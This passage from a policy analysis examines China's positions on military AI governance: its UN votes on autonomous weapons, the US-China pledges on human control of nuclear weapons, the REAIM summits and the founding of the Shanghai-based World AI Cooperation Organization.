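The simplest explanation is that a government supporting the LAWS resolution endorsed a path towards negotiations on weapons its own forces might want, while one supporting the military AI resolution agreed to attend a meeting. The military AI text also suited China's general position quite well, because it kept the subject at the UN, treated military AI as a source of benefits as well as dangers, and let governments decide later whether they wanted rules.

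China's yes vote may still have been sincere. Many other governments that voted for the military AI resolution probably also liked it because it required so little of them, and a subject this new needs some discussion before anyone can draft a rule. The vote is the clearest support in the Assembly's record for Wang's later claim that China wants the UN involved in military AI, but it is weak evidence that China wants limits on its own forces, since the resolution contained none.

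### The Secretary-General's 2025 report

António Guterres's June 2025 report (A/80/78) led to the three days of exchanges. It was the first report by a Secretary-General on military AI, and he based it on the submissions he had received, including China's.

Governments expected military AI to increase speed and make fewer errors than people do, but they also feared that it would widen the gap between strong and weak armed forces and cause unintended escalation. According to Bruun and colleagues, many governments thought the dangers were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force, which would include software like Lavender.

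Many governments wanted flexible rules that cover a system from design to use and depend on what an army does with it, since the same image-recognition program can sort supplies or select targets. Their technical suggestions included clear limits on where a system may operate, checks for bias, and records that let investigators trace how it reached a result. They also asked for "guardrails to minimize harm", nearly a year before Wang used the word. But they used it for measures that engineers and commanders could put into practice, which is more specific than anything in his speeches.

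The report listed eleven priorities for further discussion, among them common definitions, systems that directly support combat, data handling, and national rules to make private companies comply with international law. Another was transparency and confidence-building, which means steps such as exchanging information or giving notice of exercises so that neighbours do not misread them. Guterres encouraged governments to work on such measures regionally. These measures might be the easiest guardrails for China and its neighbours to accept, because they do not require anyone to give up a weapon.

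In his own conclusions, Guterres was most concerned about loss of human control, fighting in crowded cities, and uncertainty about how the law applies. He recommended that states take steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. LAWS already have such a process in the Geneva experts' group, which has a mandate, a chair and a draft text. The rest of military AI had only separate speeches, resolutions and summits. China made a similar request for an inclusive international mechanism in its November 2025 white paper, but did not say what the mechanism should produce.

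### The June 2026 exchanges in Geneva

The Assembly responded by calling only one meeting, lasting three days with two three-hour sessions a day. UN staff estimated the extra cost at about $78,000 and warned that holding the meeting would depend on the UN having enough cash. Governments were to discuss the report's findings, existing and possible new rules, and next steps. The UN's disarmament office would then write a factual summary of what participants had said, without recommending a decision, for the First Committee's session that autumn.

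Bruun and colleagues see the exchanges as a step towards the process that Guterres wanted. They suggest that the Assembly chose Geneva because it offered a decade of expertise from the talks on autonomous weapons, and because diplomats there could keep the two subjects from overlapping. Before the meeting, Russia doubted that it would be worth holding. It complained that the sponsors had left the structure and the status of the final document unclear, and predicted a repeat of the New York talks on autonomous weapons, where in its view a few states had restated familiar positions.

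The exchanges went ahead in June 2026 without the United States. China took part, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke on 15 June, less than three weeks after Wang had asked for guardrails on military use. Shen said the military application of AI had become an irreversible trend, which helps to explain what China meant by "guardrails". If armed forces are going to use AI whatever diplomats decide, guardrails can only shape how they use it. Most governments would probably accept this argument for logistics or intelligence. It is weaker for particular weapons, because governments have banned some that were already in wide use, such as chemical weapons.

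The absence of the United States limited what the meeting could achieve, since it is one of the countries whose military AI worries others most. It also let China present itself, just by attending and speaking, as the major power willing to discuss the subject at the UN. The resolution provided only for the three-day meeting and a summary, so a dedicated process would need another decision by the Assembly. China's vote on it would be better evidence of its intentions than its attendance was, particularly if the new process had a mandate to draft rules.

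### The LAWS vote of October 2026

China was one of nine states that abstained when the First Committee voted on draft resolution L.37 on 29 October 2026. The draft asked members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument covering lethal autonomous weapons systems, as Løvold reports. The 2025 text had only asked them to finish the elements of an instrument with negotiations in view. Despite the stronger request, 163 states voted for the draft, compared with the 156 that Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counted for the 2025 text. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

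China's two public reasons for abstaining in 2025 were weaker objections to this request. The request named the CCW, China's preferred forum, and included the word "lethal". In September, the Geneva experts had also adopted a common description of LAWS, with China joining the consensus, which brought governments much closer to the agreement on characteristics that China wanted before negotiations. China may have objected to other paragraphs, or may have thought that the description still did not settle which weapons a treaty would ban.

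The vote mattered more because CCW members were about to decide on the experts' next mandate, and Elmer Schialer had circulated his plan for a protocol six days earlier. Other governments used the committee's October meetings to press for a strong result. Norway wanted a mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt wanted a fixed deadline. Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats.

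If China had voted yes, Russia and the United States would have been the only permanent members of the Security Council not to support the request, assuming Britain and France voted in favour as they had in 2025. Russia could still have refused to accept negotiations. A yes vote would also have carried little risk for China, which could still have argued in Geneva for a narrow treaty or refused to join one. Its abstention therefore suggests that it did not want to commit publicly to starting negotiations on the majority's timetable.

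Three weeks later, Russian opposition weakened the text that the Review Conference adopted, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News. At that conference, China reportedly expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one. If the report is right, China went further there, where Russia could block the result, than it had in the Assembly vote, where Russia could not. It may have changed its mind, or found Schialer's plan easier to accept than the Assembly's wording. But governments counting on Chinese support for a treaty would be relying on a second-hand account of closed talks, when China's recorded vote was an abstention.

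## Pledges on nuclear weapons and responsible military AI

China has accepted two pledges on military AI outside the UN. It joined about 60 governments in a general call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023, and agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not endorse the more detailed texts that other governments adopted at summits in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. None of these pledges is legally binding, but some contain the sort of detail missing from Wang's speeches.

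### The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024

The nuclear pledge came out of a dialogue that otherwise achieved little. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese concentrated on US export controls, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but there was no second one under Biden.

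On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also said that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase that Fu Cong echoed in the Security Council almost two years later. China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters story in Dawn.

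China had never made this statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Earlier that year, the White House had disclosed that China refused to commit to it. Experts told GZERO Media for *China's nuclear noncommitment* that China had indicated to the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so officially and directly about nuclear weapons.

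The agreement required neither government to give up anything it was known to want. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that it did not arise from a fear that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. Such a promise can still be useful if each side suspects the other of planning to automate control of its nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with reducing that kind of worry about the major nuclear powers.

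### What the launch decision leaves out

Biden and Xi's pledge covers only one step in nuclear command, the leader's decision to use the weapons. Software could identify an attack, brief the leader, suggest responses and help carry out the order without breaking the pledge.

Early warning is the most worrying gap, because a president could control the decision in the sense of the Lima statement and still be misled by a false alarm. Suppose a warning program never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and that a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days the program would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would almost certainly be false. A president who knew only that the program was right on 99.99 per cent of days could easily conclude that the alarm was almost certainly real, and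 might have just a few minutes to think about it.

Intelligence reports raise a similar problem. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to stop and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. According to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster, an officer reread the report just before the operation and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot. The broadcaster has an obvious interest in publicising an American mistake, but the case is instructive because humans made every decision, and an officer with the time and curiosity to check the source prevented the boarding.

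The statement also leaves out targeting. A leader could choose a retaliatory strike from a list that software had drawn up, with little idea of how the software had weighed cities against missile silos. The two presidents did not provide for verification either. Neither government would let the other's engineers examine the software in its command bunkers, and even if one did, an update could change that software the day after the visit.

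More modest steps are possible. Chatham House suggests that either country could share its analysis of particular AI systems and their dangers, as it sees them, so the other could comment or correct its assumptions. CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, proposed moving the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Neither idea requires inspections, but both would require each side to reveal some of its fears, which is presumably why neither has happened in public.

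### Trump and Xi in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China barely discussed the subject after Biden left office. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. CNAS reports that the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and that no further talks had taken place by early May 2026.

Expectations rose before Trump's visit to Beijing that month, partly because American forces were using AI extensively in the war with Iran. Chinese analysts thought the presidents might set up channels to discuss military AI risks, or move toward more detailed talks on the 2024 nuclear understanding, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*. American media reported that autonomous weapons were on the agenda, though The Wire China notes that neither government confirmed this.

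At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed only in principle to hold government talks on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes AI as only lightly discussed there. Wang made his two UN speeches later that month, so his call for military guardrails came after China had the chance to discuss them with the United States, the country that mattered most.

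During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They scheduled the next round of AI talks for November. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News (央视新闻) that he understood the channel was already running.

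Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared such a channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Like the hotline, the channel could let a leader facing a doubtful warning ask another government whether an alarming event was deliberate. It would not limit any weapon, and it would work only if someone answered and the caller believed the answer.

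Wang said that the presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). China's official account of the talks used nearly the same words, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). "Misuse" suggests criminals and hackers more readily than armed forces, since a government rarely regards its own army's use of a weapon as misuse.

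Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump had ordered his government in September to use for AI. Bessent also said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

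As Bessent described it, this went further than the Lima pledge because it covered conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and Bessent used "any military decisions" and "major military actions" interchangeably. If only major actions require human involvement, an officer could meet the standard by ordering an offensive in which every drone chooses its own targets. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action.

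The understanding also has a weaker public record than the Lima pledge, which both governments put in writing. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The two sides may have an opportunity to do so, because they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

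Washington has not shown the same willingness to accept worldwide rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The Trump administration seems comfortable with a promise between two presidents that either can interpret for himself. China has taken part in the bilateral talks as readily as the United States, even though Wang describes the UN as the main channel.

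### The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command

Governments without nuclear weapons have tried to widen the pledge through the UN. In his June 2025 report on military AI, António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on using nuclear weapons, as Bruun and colleagues note. That November, the General Assembly's First Committee adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8. The sponsors asked nuclear-armed states to keep any of these systems that use AI under human control and oversight.

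The United States and Russia were among the eight opponents. The United States voted against the measure even though human control over nuclear launches has long been its policy. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on Biden's National Security Council, said in 2024 that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that all countries should commit to this.

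The resolution's scope probably explains much of the opposition, because it extends to sensors, analysis and communications, which Biden and Xi's pledge did not cover. A military that plans to use AI to sort radar data may be willing to promise that a president will give any order to use nuclear weapons, but still refuse to have the Assembly discuss its use of AI in radar. Washington's general objection to UN control over AI also applied, and the 2017 ban treaty had already given the nuclear powers a reason to distrust the Assembly on nuclear weapons.

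Some of this is reasonable. AI that filters out sunlight on clouds might have prevented the false alarm of five missiles that Stanislav Petrov faced, so banning all AI from warning systems could make a mistake more likely. But the sponsors asked for human oversight, not such a ban, and a government confident in its own oversight would lose little by agreeing.

### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

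The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began as an attempt to make progress faster than the UN could. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed its call to action. They agreed that military AI needed safeguards and human oversight, and invited countries to write national strategies and principles for using it. The text was modest enough for almost any government to accept. China's representative, Tan Jian, nonetheless told the meeting that countries should work through the UN and not seek absolute military advantage through AI.

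The summit also led to an independent expert commission, whose task was to recommend what governments and others should do in the short and long term. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, during the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues.

The United States presented the first version of its Political Declaration at the February meeting in The Hague and launched the declaration with other governments that November. It asks armed forces to review the legality of AI weapons, test them throughout their life cycles, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. The first version included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons,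 which the United States dropped before the launch.

That promise was repeated at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, where some 60 of about 100 countries adopted the Blueprint for Action. They agreed that military AI must comply with national and international law and should be "ethical and human-centric", and that people remain responsible for its effects. They also wanted to prevent AI from being used to spread weapons of mass destruction. The United States endorsed the text, but China did not.

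| | Endorsed by | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 | No | Yes |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The third summit, postponed from September 2025, met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The declaration's 20 principles were more practical than those of The Hague. They included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said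 governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because each wanted responsible limits but feared its adversaries would ignore them.

The American refusal is the more revealing of the two because it was new. Three months earlier, the United States had still been willing to discuss military AI outside the UN. The A Coruña meeting was outside the UN, its declaration was voluntary, and much of the text resembled what the United States had asked other countries to sign in 2023. The change of administration explains the refusal better than anything in the declaration.

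China had been more consistent. It had said in The Hague that it wanted the work done at the UN, and it endorsed neither the Seoul text nor the A Coruña one. Its absence therefore cannot explain the drop from about 60 endorsements in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña.

### Whether China refused to ban AI from nuclear weapons

China did not sign the Blueprint at the Seoul summit, but the Blueprint was not a ban and was mostly about uses of AI other than controlling nuclear weapons. The AFP story that Fortune ran after the summit, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), has a misleading headline, though it explains that the text was non-binding and set no penalties. About 40 other countries at the summit did not adopt the Blueprint either, and not adopting it doesn't show that a country wants AI to control nuclear weapons.

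China could have had many reasons to decline the Blueprint in September. It might have objected to the passages on conventional weapons, the choice of forum or the hosts' exclusion of Russia over the war in Ukraine. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment. Two months later Xi accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China had rejected such control on principle.

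The nuclear clause may still have been part of the problem, because it went well beyond what Xi accepted in Lima. In Seoul, governments called for "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover the warning program and the briefing, and "executing" would cover what crews and machines do after the order. China may have been willing to promise that a person decides, but not to make promises about the software used to advise that person. The United States accepted the wider wording in 2024 and then agreed on the narrower wording with China, which suggests that China would not agree to more.

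The headline is therefore exaggerated, but it has a factual basis. Before November 2024, China had declined to make a direct statement on AI and nuclear launches, and American officials had criticised it for that. Repeating the headline now without mentioning the Lima statement gives an outdated account of China's position.

### The UN or smaller groups

China's strongest argument for the UN is about who gets to take part. The hosts of a summit decide whom to invite, and a text agreed by a few dozen governments can become the standard that others are held to when they buy weapons or join military exercises. Countries that do not build advanced AI may still suffer from its use in war, and each of them has a vote in the General Assembly. A summit without Russia also cannot produce a commitment from the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

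Supporters of the summits reply that if every government must agree, the least willing one can hold up the rest. The Geneva talks are evidence for this, since a single government can block a text there. Friendly governments can agree on testing and training within two days, put them into practice, and invite others to join later. On this view, a government that insists on the UN may be choosing the forum where it can most easily delay while sounding cooperative.

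That suspicion is not quite fair to China, because not all UN forums give it a veto. No country has one in the General Assembly, where the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject of their summits. China voted for their resolution on military AI in 2025, after declining to endorse the Blueprint from South Korea's summit a year earlier. The same two governments were behind both texts, so the change of forum may well have mattered, as China says. But the resolution also asked for much less than the Blueprint did, so China may have objected more to the Blueprint's commitments than to the summit.

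China has not strictly followed its own rule about working through the UN either. It endorsed the call to action in The Hague and made its only specific nuclear promise to the United States alone. These exceptions were sensible, since two nuclear rivals can settle some things better between themselves than among 193 governments. But they make it harder to argue that the forum alone kept China from endorsing the Seoul and A Coruña texts. China could remove much of the doubt by proposing the same measures on testing, chains of command and nuclear warning systems at the UN, where its objection to the summits would not apply.

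It is now much harder to argue that the summits are the faster route. When the United States endorsed their texts, the organisers could say that at least one leading military power had accepted them. The A Coruña summit produced more detailed principles, but fewer governments endorsed them, and neither of the two countries with the most advanced military AI did.

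## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

China was founding an AI organisation outside the UN while urging other governments to work through the UN. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) went from a proposal in July 2025 to a signed treaty in July 2026, and by November China counted 38 founding members. Chinese officials describe it as a body for training, technical standards and access to technology, mainly for developing countries. Its stated purposes are broad enough to include military AI, but China's public summary of the treaty does not mention the subject.

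### The proposal of July 2025

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. China resubmitted the text two years later to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). The initiative opens with AI's great opportunities and unforeseeable risks, and gives development and security equal weight. In it, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. China also supports discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI.

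The institution China later founded is outside that framework. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, which included exporting American AI systems to allies. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's speech. Its 13 points covered topics such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use, safety and help for developing countries, and none was devoted to military AI.

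Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said the new organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Under that plan, WAICO would have begun by writing rules, even if only voluntary ones, but by the time it had members, Chinese officials were talking more about training and practical projects.

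Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. Wang Yi told the Security Council in May 2026 that China was preparing the organisation. In mid-June officials were still "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No other government had formally announced it would join. The treaty was ready for signature a month later.

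### The signing and the first 29 members

Wang signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July, seven weeks after his second UN speech, as António Guterres watched. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Russia sent a deputy head of President Putin's office, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. The ministry named no defence minister among the signatories, as one would expect, since the members joined mainly for economic reasons.

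The World AI Conference opened the next day, and Xi announced there that WAICO had come into being. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The conference was also a major trade event, where a developing country's minister who had signed the treaty on Thursday could look at Chinese AI products on Friday. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports 1,117 exhibitors and intended purchases worth 20.36 billion yuan, about $3 billion.

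Chinese and foreign reports all give the number of first signatories as 29, but it is unclear whether this includes China. The Foreign Ministry said that Wang signed for China and that representatives of 29 countries signed, which could mean 29 signatures or 30. *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, says more clearly that Russia, China and 27 other countries signed. The Reuters breakdown in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, and China would be the 29th.

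The 29 original signatories very probably include China, since Sputnik's wording leaves little doubt. The later counts are less clear. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, but the ministry counted 38 founding members in November. Counting China separately from the 29 would explain the difference, but one more signature after July would explain it equally well.

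### What is known about the agreement

In its summary, the Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its headquarters are in Shanghai. The RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications ministries, lists three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together, and supporting open-source development, in which programmers publish software for others to use and change.

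The ministry's summary does not cover the organisation's internal bodies, voting rules or budget, how countries can join later, or what must happen for the treaty to take effect. These provisions matter more than the aims, which hardly any government would dispute. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015, votes depend largely on how much capital each member has subscribed. China has about a quarter of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need three quarters. An organisation with one vote per member and shared funding would be much harder for China to control. If China paid most of the costs, it might have much more influence than the other members even with equal votes.

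Russia's handling of the treaty suggests that WAICO's powers are limited. The Russian cabinet approved the signing in an order published on 17 July, the day after the ceremony, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. In November the government accepted the agreement by a separate decision. Under Russia's 1995 law on treaties, parliament must ratify a treaty if it lets an international organisation make decisions that bind Russia or concerns disarmament or arms control. The government accepted the agreement without parliamentary ratification, which suggests that the agreement does neither. This evidence is indirect, since governments sometimes interpret such requirements loosely, but it fits everything China has said about the organisation.

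The eight countries that signed at the end of July, after the ceremony, evidently counted as founding members too, because the ministry's November total would otherwise make no sense. The ministry has continued to invite others, so joining seems to require little more than a government's willingness, as Ma had promised.

### Ratification and entry into force

A country that signs a treaty like this one usually has to ratify it at home before being bound by it. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily published as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying and that 38 countries were founding members, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson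 Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026).

Both the Chinese and English versions of Guo's remarks suggest that WAICO was still being set up in November, and he did not announce that the agreement was in force. In the Chinese version, published by Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), he speaks of the organisation's *choujian*, or preparatory, process. The official English version says that China will promote its "physical operation", an awkward translation of a phrase that means making it work as an actual institution.

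Russia published its decision to accept the agreement on its official legal portal on 18 November. The government told its foreign ministry to notify China, which suggests that China is the depositary, the state that keeps the treaty's papers and records who has joined. China and Russia had therefore both completed their domestic steps. Whether two countries are enough depends on the treaty's terms, and many treaties require more. The infrastructure bank needed ten, and its agreement took effect six months after the first signatures. Xi's July announcement that WAICO had come into being was true politically but premature in law, since the official statements of November indicate that it was still a signed treaty with a growing number of ratifications and not yet a functioning organisation.

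*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, explains the hurry by arguing that AI is advancing quickly while its governance is fragmented and lags behind, and that developing countries are badly under-represented. It presents China's ratification in under four months as proof of commitment. The complaint about representation is fair, but fragmentation is a weaker argument for WAICO, because a new organisation adds to the number of bodies dealing with AI unless it replaces or coordinates some of them.

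### Who joined and who stayed out

The following table combines the Reuters breakdown with the countries that signed at the end of July. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names those countries and counts China as the 29th signatory.

| Region | 16 July | 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
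| Africa | 10 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The first Asian members include Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. The first African members include Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

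The United States, Canada, Britain and the members of the European Union have not joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. China is the only country with leading AI companies that has joined. China and Russia are the only permanent members of the Security Council to have joined. Chinese accounts name only some of the Asian members, and do not name India, Japan or South Korea among them.

By contrast, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Australia and South Korea joined the infrastructure bank as founding members, although Washington had discouraged its allies from doing so. A bank offers contracts and a return on capital, and in 2015 European governments were less worried about depending on China. They may also have seen little use for an AI organisation that mainly helps countries that lack AI.

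WAICO is also small compared with the UN's own meetings. The Global Dialogue in Geneva, held ten days before the signing, drew delegations from more than four times as many countries as China later counted as founding members. Many countries that sent representatives to Shanghai did not sign. It is too early to treat 38 as the limit, because some may need longer to consult their parliaments and the total rose by about a third in under four months.

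### What WAICO offers its members

Most of what China advertised in July comes from the Chinese government, not WAICO. Xi pledged 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years. He also promised to develop AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU is to operate in 30 countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年7月17日)* (2026).

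These offers are useful but modest. If the 5,000 training places over five years were spread evenly across some 130 developing countries, each country would get about eight a year. That could train the staff of a small government office but would not create an AI industry. The weather system may do more good, because early flood warnings save lives even in countries with no AI specialists.

The conference also produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to China Daily. Its participants were a much wider group than the countries that had signed the treaty the day before. The plans may well become WAICO's first programme of work, but its members did not produce them as an organisation. The host also issued a statement in its own name, which commits other governments to even less than the plans do.

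In October China published a progress report on its 2024 action plan for building AI skills abroad, work it had done without WAICO. The report emphasises projects that respond to what recipients ask for, and treats access to technology as a starting point and independent development as the goal. Guo presented it on 26 October as evidence that China was keeping its commitments, and ended by inviting more countries to join WAICO, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026).

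China can train foreign officials and give away software without an organisation, but a treaty makes the help look less like a favour from Beijing. It gives recipients a formal say in what they receive, at least if the voting rules are fair, and it could bring in money and expertise from other members such as Brazil and Russia. Unlike bilateral aid, it also gives China a group of governments that can agree on technical standards and then support them together elsewhere.

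WAICO could probably have the most influence through standards. Suppose its members agree on a common format for connecting AI programs to government databases, and Chinese companies already use that format. A health ministry that buys a compatible system will find it expensive to switch to an American supplier later. The members may still gain, because a shared format can also let them replace one Chinese supplier with another, or with a local company. Open-source models also strengthen their position, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it after a quarrel with the country that made it.

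### Whether WAICO is an alternative to the UN

WAICO fits poorly with Wang's request in May that countries not "establish alternatives" to existing organisations. The day after the signing, a journalist from the Chinese news site The Paper asked the Foreign Ministry how WAICO related to the UN's AI bodies.

The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework. He cited China's support for the Global Digital Compact and a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had steered through the General Assembly by consensus. These contributions show that China also works at the UN, but Lin did not say how WAICO would divide the work with the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, or whether it would report to any UN body.

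Wang gave Guterres a more direct answer on the same day. He named three purposes for WAICO, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026): to promote AI development that benefits everyone, to help developing countries avoid a new divide, and to support the UN in "playing its primary role in the field of AI". On this account, WAICO does practical work that the UN lacks the money or staff to do, while governments continue to settle general principles at the UN.

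There is a good case for this division, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can train thousands of officials or maintain shared software. Wang's warning in May was also mainly about governments that abandon existing institutions and build replacements. China has not left either body, so by that measure WAICO is an addition to them.

The argument is weaker for standards, because the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency to which almost every country belongs, already develops technical standards for AI. WAICO's members could agree on standards first and then vote for them as a group at the Union, which would be an ordinary use of the UN. But if they applied their own standards without going through the Union, WAICO would be an alternative to a UN body in Wang's sense.

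Guterres supported the project. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he told the conference WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. In China's account of his meeting with Wang, he also said the UN was ready to support WAICO in playing an important role. His presence at the signing made it hard to claim that China was acting against the UN's wishes.

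His endorsement has limits. A Secretary-General cannot commit member states, and Guterres's term was due to end five months later. The warmest words attributed to him come from the Chinese ministry's summary of a private meeting. In his public speech, he said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Developing countries can cite that statement in favour of WAICO, where they are the majority, but it is also a reason to prefer the General Assembly, where every nation already has a seat.

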